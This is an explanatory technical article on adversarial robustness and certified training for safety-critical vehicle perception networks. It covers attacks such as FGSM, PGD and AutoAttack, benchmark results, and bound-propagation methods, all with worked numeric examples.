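# Robust training of neural networks for safety-critical perception

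## What robust training is, and the problem it answers

Robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that small changes to an input do not cause large changes in the output. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, after finding in 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a photograph could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Developers of autonomous vehicles have since taken an interest because their vehicles rely on perception networks, which are neural networks that use camera, lidar or radar data to detect the objects, lanes or signals that the vehicle acts on.

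### How a perception network works and learns

The input to a camera-based perception network is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In this section they run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The output depends on the task. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible label ("red light", "green light", "no light"), and its output label is the one with the highest logit. A detector also outputs the position and size of a box around each object. Other networks output a distance or an angle.

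A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, which *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes. Each node in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. "Weights" is the usual shorthand for all the adjustable numbers, including biases.

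Training sets the network's weights using labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on one example. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is near zero when the correct label's logit is far above the others and grows as that logit falls behind. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples to reduce the average loss over the training data. That average covers only the images in the data set, so it doesn't directly constrain the output for an image that differs from one of them by one grey level in a few pixels.

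### Adversarial examples

The gradient of the loss can also be computed with respect to the input image. It then gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. Someone can use this information to change the image so that the network fails.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this kind of information to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. They called the changed images adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they found changes that switched the label of photographs from the correct one to "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 over 64 images. Many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one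 training run.

Testing a network with random noise can miss its weakness to changes chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, such changes, with an average size of 0.058, reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an explanation that does not require a deep network. Suppose a grey image has 10,000 pixels and its score is a weighted sum of them, where every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and a positive score means "red light". Suppose also that each pixel can change by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half steps on a camera's 255-step scale.

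An attacker who knows the weights can raise the score by brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, for a total shift of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel is brightened or darkened by 0.01, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller.

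If the image starts with a score of 0.5, the attacker can flip the classifier's answer with half of the permitted change. Random noise would have to shift the score by fifty times its typical amount to do the same, and the chance of that on any one try is below one in 10^500. No feasible amount of random testing would therefore reveal the weakness.

In general, if the permitted change is ε, the average weight has size m and there are n inputs, a chosen change shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while random noise grows only with its square root. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

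x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

With ε at 0.25, people can still read the altered handwritten digits, but one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them. Adding random noise of the same size during training lowered the error rate only to 86.2%.

The linear explanation is incomplete for trained deep networks, which are not weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption, that a network is linear over the short path from an image to its adversarial version. It found that the path crosses several linear pieces, and more of them than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic about many small changes adding up still holds.

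Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that for convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights, a single gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%. The length of the step is ‖x‖/√d, up to a constant factor, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector and d is the number of inputs. This is consistent with the worked example, where an image with every pixel at 0.5 has length 50, and 50/√10,000 is 0.5, the exact length of the change that cancels a score of 0.5. The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not apply to networks that use the ReLU. It is better evidence that this design is prone to the weakness than that any particular vehicle's network has it.

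### Perturbation sets and local robustness

Anyone who wants to require robustness has to say against what. The perturbation set is the set of changed versions of an input over which the output has to hold. The commonest choice is the epsilon-ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of the original, and the distance can be one of several norms:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker in the worked example had an l-infinity ball of radius 0.01.
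- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A value of ε means little without the norm. The attacker's 10,000 changes of 0.01 have an l2 length of 1.0, so an l2 ball of radius 1.0 contains that attack. It also contains an attack that changes only one pixel, from black to white, which the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 excludes.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the l-infinity ball by noting that an 8-bit camera discards differences below 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. But the ball is a poor model of a sticker on a road sign, so researchers use other sets of allowed changes for that case. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) allows any change inside a patch that covers 2.4% of the image, and none outside it.

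Local robustness is the property that the output stays correct, or within a tolerance, over the whole perturbation set around one input. For a classifier, an input x with true label y and an epsilon-ball, the requirement is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network's label for x′ is y

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use this form in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Katz and colleagues start from a slightly weaker one, which only requires the label to match the network's own label for x. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout the ball would satisfy that version, so the stronger form is better for a safety argument.

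For a numeric output f and a tolerance τ, the requirement becomes:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

Katz and colleagues apply this form to a classifier's scores, and prefer it because it still makes sense for an input near the border between two labels. It also suits distances and angles. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), for example, uses a tolerance of 10 degrees for a predicted angle. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, its method reaches a certified accuracy of 95%, against 39% and 2% for the two methods the paper compares it with.

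As Katz and colleagues point out, a proof of local robustness at one input may not hold for inputs that nobody checked. Somebody also has to choose ε, and a value that is reasonable for a clear picture of a red light may be too strict for a picture on the border between two labels. Global robustness would remove the problem of unchecked inputs by covering every pair of nearby inputs in a region, but *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver that Katz and colleagues use, reports proofs of it only for small networks. In practice, people check local robustness at many test inputs and report the share that pass.

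### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training images. Robust training replaces the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere in that image's perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum. In the notation used here, with θ for the weights and S(x) for the perturbation set around x, it is:

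min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by making a permitted change to an image while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change can cause an error on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

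The inner maximum is easy to find for the weighted sum in the worked example, because the signs of the weights give the worst change directly. In a ReLU network, the worst direction depends on which ReLUs pass values on and which output zero, and changing the pixels switches some of them. With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n combinations, and an exact solver may have to check them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth on every instance.

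Katz and colleagues checked a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network with only 300 ReLUs at five inputs and three tolerances. Most of the fifteen checks finished within half an hour on one machine, but the slowest took more than ten hours (38,161 seconds). Solvers have improved a great deal since 2017, yet Kaulen and colleagues still describe hard instances as often infeasible with reasonable computing resources. A training run would need to repeat these checks for every image as the weights change.

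So training methods approximate the inner maximum, and they can do it from either side. Adversarial training searches for a bad input and trains on the worst one found. The loss there can equal the true maximum but never exceed it, and a better search might find something worse. Certified training computes a bound that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the perturbation set. The bound holds for every input in the set, though it may lie far above the true maximum, in which case training penalises the network for failures that cannot happen. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the two in one line:

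loss at the input found by search ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ computed bound

Their own method mixes the two, as do most of the best recent certified training methods.

### Three measures of accuracy

The same squeeze appears when researchers evaluate a finished network. They report three figures:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network gets right.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack. A stronger attack can only lower the figure, so it is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy.
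- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the answer right over the whole perturbation set. A better verifier, or more time, can only raise it, so it is a lower bound.

The true figure for those test inputs lies between the last two, and the gap between them can be small or very large. The table shows results from Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and results for one network from the traffic-sign study. That study uses PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies many masked copies of each image, and compares an ordinary network with one trained to handle the masks.

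| Test set and perturbation set | Training | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, ε = 2/255 | Certified | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Traffic signs, 2.4% patch | Ordinary, with PatchCleanser | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Traffic signs, 2.4% patch | Mask-aware, with PatchCleanser | 80.9% | 53.5% |

The certified CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy lies within a band of about three percentage points, while the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%. The lower bound is near zero because so little could be proved, which does not mean that the network is fragile. When Melis and colleagues tried to verify the network on the first ten test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the verifier proved none of them in time. The adversarially trained network also has the higher clean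 accuracy, 88.67% against 79.21%, so a buyer comparing only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack would choose it and get almost no provable robustness.

The gap between the traffic-sign figures is wide for a different reason. The attack targeted the undefended network, and patches designed against the defence would probably do more damage, so 80.9% is a loose upper estimate. The certified 53.5% holds against any patch of that size, but it covers only digital patches and comes from a single training run, tested on 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

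### Hostile and natural perturbations

The inner maximum represents the worst case, as if an opponent chose every pixel, which is not how rain and low sun alter an image. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by German car makers, suppliers and research institutes, finds that networks are generally not resilient to either common perturbations or adversarial attacks, and covers the two in separate chapters. It also lists changing weather and camera setups among the reasons the images a car encounters on the road differ from those in its training data.

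The worked example shows why the separation is sensible. Random sensor noise within the 0.01 limit moves the score by about 0.01, so a worst-case guarantee is far stronger than that noise requires. If fog brightens the dark parts of the picture by 0.2, the change is twenty times the limit, so the foggy image falls outside the epsilon-ball and a proof about the ball does not cover it. The usual measure for such changes is corruption robustness, which is how well accuracy holds under natural degradations such as noise, blur, fog or glare. It is measured by testing on a sample of degraded images, and a good result is little evidence of robustness to a deliberate attack.

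### The proposal

A perception network learns its task from examples, so engineers have no written specification to check it against. In *PaRoT*, Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020) see this as a fundamental problem for regulatory acceptance. Local robustness is a specification that a computer can check, at least input by input, and Katz and colleagues argue that it is desirable for every network. Robust training can make that property hold for many more inputs than ordinary training does. The proposal is that this should make black-box perception networks easier to assure and easier for regulators to accept.

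## Training on the worst inputs a search can find

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging version that a search can find in its perturbation set, and trains the network to label that version correctly. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used as the basis for the method in 2017. Most later variants keep PGD and change the loss, the number of search steps or the training data.

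### The algorithm

For an l-infinity ball of radius ε, one round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point in its epsilon-ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
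4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are:

x′ ← project( x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x′) )

The fast gradient sign method from the previous section makes this move once, with α equal to ε and no random start.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and ran the search for seven steps of 2/255. Seven steps can move a pixel by up to 14/255, and its allowed range is 16/255 wide, so the search can reach either end of the range from most starting points. The search starts from a new random point each time an image comes up in training.

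Step 5 treats the attacked image as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it proves that the gradient at the exact worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since a ReLU network is not smooth and PGD only approximates the worst input. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

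### What it does to a linear classifier

A classifier that uses a weighted sum needs no search, because a formula gives the worst case. Let the score be w·x + b and the correct label y be +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who can change pixel i by at most ε can lower the margin by at most ε|w_i| through that pixel. Adding this up over all pixels gives ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w:

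worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

The 10,000-pixel classifier in the previous section had weights of ±0.01, so their l1 norm was 100. With ε at 0.01, the attacker again removes 1.0 from the margin.

Adversarial training therefore penalizes every weight. Suppose that the value of pixel i lies, on average, a distance s_i from the midpoint between the two classes, on the side of the correct label. A weight on that pixel adds s_i|w_i| to the average margin, and the attacker subtracts ε|w_i|, so the weight increases the average margin under attack only if s_i is larger than ε.

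Suppose the 100 pixels showing a traffic light's lamp have an s of 0.3, and the other 9,900 have an s of 0.005, perhaps because the lamp casts a faint glow. All the weights again have size 0.01, and ε is 0.01.

| Pixels | Added to the clean margin | Removed by the attacker | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lamp pixels | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.290 |
| 9,900 other pixels | 0.495 | 0.990 | −0.495 |
| Total | 0.795 | 1.000 | −0.205 |

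The classifier is right on a typical clean image and wrong under attack. If training shrinks the 9,900 weak weights to zero, the worst-case margin rises from −0.205 to 0.290, but the clean margin falls from 0.795 to 0.300 because the faint glow carried information about the label. Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy, perhaps partly because they give up many weak but useful cues.

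### How well the search works

A deep network has no such formula, so the value of the training depends on how close PGD gets to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they also say the search could have missed isolated, much worse inputs.

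Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from ordinary images. A much wider network trained against PGD reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% with ordinary training.

The network's accuracy under attack fell as the attacker searched harder, from 56.1% against the one-step method to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A network for handwritten digits was 93.2% accurate against one 40-step run per image and 89.3% accurate against twenty 100-step runs.

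These attackers knew the network's weights. In the 2017 experiments, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 64.2% against attacks built on a separately trained copy and 86.0% against attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy. An attacker without access to the weights of a vehicle's network would also be less effective, but keeping the weights secret is not a reliable defense.

### Defences that hid their gradients

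PGD fails if the gradient does not lead towards damaging inputs. Some proposed defences made the gradient useless but left the damaging inputs in place. For example, if a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to search in. A slightly larger change can still push pixels over a rounding threshold and change the predicted label. Randomness inside a network causes a similar problem, because the gradient differs from one pass to the next.

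Such a defence scores well under PGD without being robust. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several published defences owed their results to this effect, and broke them with attacks designed to get around it.

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of expert time and makes results hard to compare. In 2020, Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune (listed in *Auto-ART*, 2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

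*RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies it was used to recheck, and *Auto-ART* reports that the drop was often more than ten percentage points. The drop can be large even for recent methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one of its networks scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

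*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) turned the test into a public ranking. It includes only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust. The ranking also accepts results from stronger, custom-built attacks and lists the lowest accuracy found for each defence.

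RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes many failed defences. Four published in 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It measured one network's robust accuracy at 71.28%, but the figure fell to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks built on the model that the network's developers had started from. Another network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

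*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also questions the benchmark itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the attack easy to detect, and that the results depend on image resolution. The paper uses a milder test in its own comparison because AutoAttack reduces nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. Both tests led to the same conclusions in almost every configuration. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

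### TRADES and early stopping

These figures come from RobustBench, a common ranking that lets readers compare training methods researchers originally tested with different attacks. They are for CIFAR-10 with ε at or very near 8/255. WideResNet is a common family of image networks, and the two numbers after its name give depth and width.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
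|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD (2017 method) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| "Free" training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| "Fast" one-step training | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. It splits the objective into one term for accuracy on the original image and one for consistency around it:

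loss = CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and f(x) here is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The search is for the input in the ball that changes the network's prediction most, whatever the correct label is.

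The number β sets the weight of the consistency term. When β is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. A larger β makes the network's predictions more consistent but fits the labels less closely. The accuracy term is still needed because a network that gave the same wrong answer throughout the ball would satisfy the consistency term.

On a network of the same size, TRADES scores nine points higher than the 2017 method under attack and about two points lower on clean images. Some of that advantage may not come from the loss function, because PGD with early stopping does just as well, although on a wider network. *Auto-ART* also notes a later finding that TRADES can hide gradients under certain settings.

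Early stopping helps because of robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a small network trained on ten-step PGD. After 100 passes through the training data, the trainer cuts the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. Accuracy on attacked test images jumps, then falls as training continues.

The remedy is to keep the weights from the point in training when accuracy under attack was highest. The trainer should measure that accuracy on a separate set of validation images, because using the test set to choose the weights would inflate the reported result.

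Researchers have proposed many other changes to the loss and the network, but the gains on small networks are modest. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares a range of these methods on a small network. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a 2020 method reaches 50.09% accuracy and a 2023 method reaches 49.40%, with clean accuracies of 81.11% and 81.90%. The activation-amplification paper reports a larger gain, 4.99 points over plain adversarial training, from changing how a small network processes its internal signals, but the change also lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

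### The cost of searching, and the collapse of one-step training

Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten steps are now common on CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training iteration then takes nine times as much compute as in ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run. The extra compute is needed only during training, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

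Taking one search step instead of ten reduces the computation. "Fast" training does this from a random starting point, and "free" training uses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. At 8/255, both come within three points of the 2017 method in the table.

One-step training can also fail completely, an effect called catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks overfit to the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces. Training can lower the loss on those examples by changing the network's response so that one full-length step lands on a harmless image. A search with several smaller steps still finds damaging images elsewhere in the ball.

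*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. At an ε of 2/255, a network trained with the fast gradient sign method had 74.72% robust accuracy. At 12/255, robust accuracy was 0.00% in all three training runs.

Clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse. The collapsed networks averaged 80.23% on clean images, while the two modified one-step methods that did not collapse averaged 62.56% and 71.12%. Those two methods kept robust accuracies of 30.17% and 32.13%.

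*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar pattern for free training at four increasing perturbation sizes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 40.23% to 28.04%, then to zero at the two largest sizes. With ten-step PGD, it declined gradually from 46.95% to 11.48%. A developer who uses a one-step method to save money therefore has to check it with a multi-step attack, which would expose the collapse immediately.

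### More data and larger networks

The largest gains since 2020 have come from extra training images, most of them synthetic. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model trained on them can produce millions more. The results below are again from RobustBench at 8/255. The first four rows use WideResNet-70-16, and the last uses a deeper network.

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
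|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic (WideResNet-94-16) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Between the first row and the fourth, robust accuracy rises by 13.55 points and clean accuracy by almost 8. The training recipes also changed in other ways over those years, so the images may not explain the whole gain. But TRADES and early stopping raised robustness while lowering clean accuracy somewhat, whereas here both rose. Image quality also matters, since 50 million images from a better generator helped more than 100 million from an older one.

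Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the record in the last row, studied how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The exponents α and β, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight above, determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. In the full formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The team fitted the basic formula to 40 training runs on images from their best generator, then used runs on three lower-quality sets to fit the effect of image quality. The full formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets they left out of the fitting.

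According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. The formula also implies that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, while the record holder, with 267 million, scored 70.69%. A network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training computation, which makes smaller networks practical where they have to run quickly on limited hardware, as in a vehicle.

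Under the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% with further scaling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their record run used somewhat more than 10^21. The estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it does make it unlikely that scale alone will solve the problem.

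The team also checked whether 100% robust accuracy was possible. Three members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record network. In 727 of them, the original label no longer fitted because the attack had left no clear object or produced a recognisable object of another class. If people classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

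The study was small and the people who carried it out knew its purpose, but the finding matters for anyone who writes a robustness requirement. At 8/255, on images only 32 pixels wide, the epsilon-ball around a picture of a horse can contain pictures that people would no longer call a horse. If the label must stay the same throughout that ball, the required answer is wrong for some inputs.

### ImageNet and large vision models

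Road images have far more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so results on ImageNet are more relevant to perception networks. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test networks on it with ε at 4/255. The best network listed by Croce and colleagues has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50, a common and much smaller network, has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The second-place network has 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 tested.

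Wang and colleagues report a considerably higher figure, 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same ε, which is missing from that list. They trained a network of about one billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. They trained it only against l-infinity changes, but it also beat the previous best l-infinity-trained networks by about 14 points against l2 attacks.

To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one search step, then finished with a short period on full-size images with three steps. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images in the long first stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points. Accuracy under PGD was 52.5% with the final stage and 39.3% without it.

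The 2024 result of 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. The ranking may be missing newer results. In August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to RobustBench's code since March 2025.

Recent work has moved towards large pretrained models, especially CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can label pictures in categories it was never explicitly trained on. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes models built on CLIP as highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It finds that brief adversarial training after the main training greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. It therefore uses adversarial training from the beginning, which requires repeating the main training, the most compute-intensive stage.

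*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) keeps the short final stage but runs it on web images and captions like those CLIP was originally trained on. Averaged over its test sets and attacks, robust accuracy reaches 38.39% and clean accuracy 55.84%. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) argues that adversarial fine-tuning makes the image encoder less expressive, and advises caution about relying on it alone to protect large pretrained models.

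Training on more ordinary data does not replace training on worst-case inputs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on about a million to several billion images and finds that careful selection of the images matters more than their number. Developers who build a perception system on a large pretrained model therefore cannot assume that its scale has made it robust.

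### What a robust accuracy figure is evidence of

A robust accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 test images means that the attack produced a changed version of each of the other 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and anyone can check those failures. Four search methods found no such version for the remaining 7,371 images, but each of them may still have one somewhere in its ball.

A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness for some defences than for others. The standard method has held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest PGD attack in 2017, and the method's entry in the ranking is 44.04% under AutoAttack. Defences that alter the network's structure or gradients have a worse record, so the accuracy reported for such a defence is little evidence of robustness until someone has tried to break the defence with an attack designed for it.

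One model on RobustBench's list allows a direct check of how many failures AutoAttack misses, because its developers used certified training, which trains a network on computed bounds. The model's accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and provably at least 32.24%, so the search missed failures on at most 0.4% of the images, or about 40 out of 10,000.

That is encouraging for AutoAttack, but the network is small, its training made it easy to verify, and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The record networks have no useful lower bound to compare with their scores, and the adversarially trained network in the previous section had almost none even at the much smaller ε of 2/255.

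## Training on guaranteed output bounds

Certified training bounds the worst-case loss by passing the whole perturbation set through the network as a simple shape, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can give for those inputs. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the worst point of the final shape.

Unlike PGD, this calculation cannot miss a damaging input. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in which 200 steps of PGD, repeated from ten random starting points, failed to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search of the same epsilon-ball found a version that the network labelled "two".

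### Interval bound propagation

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit but does not capture how the numbers depend on each other. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes each layer's box from the previous layer's box. The first box is the l-infinity ball, centred on the image with radius ε for every pixel.

For an affine layer (weighted sums plus biases, including convolutions) with weights W and biases b, the new box is:

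new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius is multiplied by |W| because variation in any input widens the range of the sum, whether its weight is positive or negative.

A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP only has to apply the ReLU to the two ends of the range:

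new lower limit = max(0, centre − radius)

new upper limit = max(0, centre + radius)

A small network shows the method at work. It has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1. The margin is the correct label's lead over the other label:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.8)

margin = h1 + h2 − 0.1

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
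| x2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x1 − x2, and h1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| x1 + x2 − 0.8, and h2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| margin | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The range IBP computes for the margin includes negative values, so IBP gives no certificate, even though the network is robust. Neither sum drops below zero anywhere in the ball, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, and the margin simplifies to 2·x1 − 0.9. Since x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the true range is 0.1 to 0.5.

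IBP's error comes from combining the lowest value of h1 with the lowest value of h2. No single input produces both, because the first occurs when x2 is 0.5 and the second when x2 is 0.3.

### Zonotopes

Abstract interpretation, an idea from program analysis, tracks a set of possible values using a simple shape that encloses them. The shape can be a box, but a zonotope is more precise because it expresses every quantity in terms of the same few unknowns, so the representation shows which inputs the quantities share.

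In the example, let p and q be unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Then:

x1 = 0.6 + 0.1p

x2 = 0.4 + 0.1q

h1 = 0.2 + 0.1p − 0.1q

h2 = 0.2 + 0.1p + 0.1q

margin = 0.3 + 0.2p

The two q terms cancel, so the margin runs from 0.1 to 0.5, which is the true range. The zonotope proves that the network is robust.

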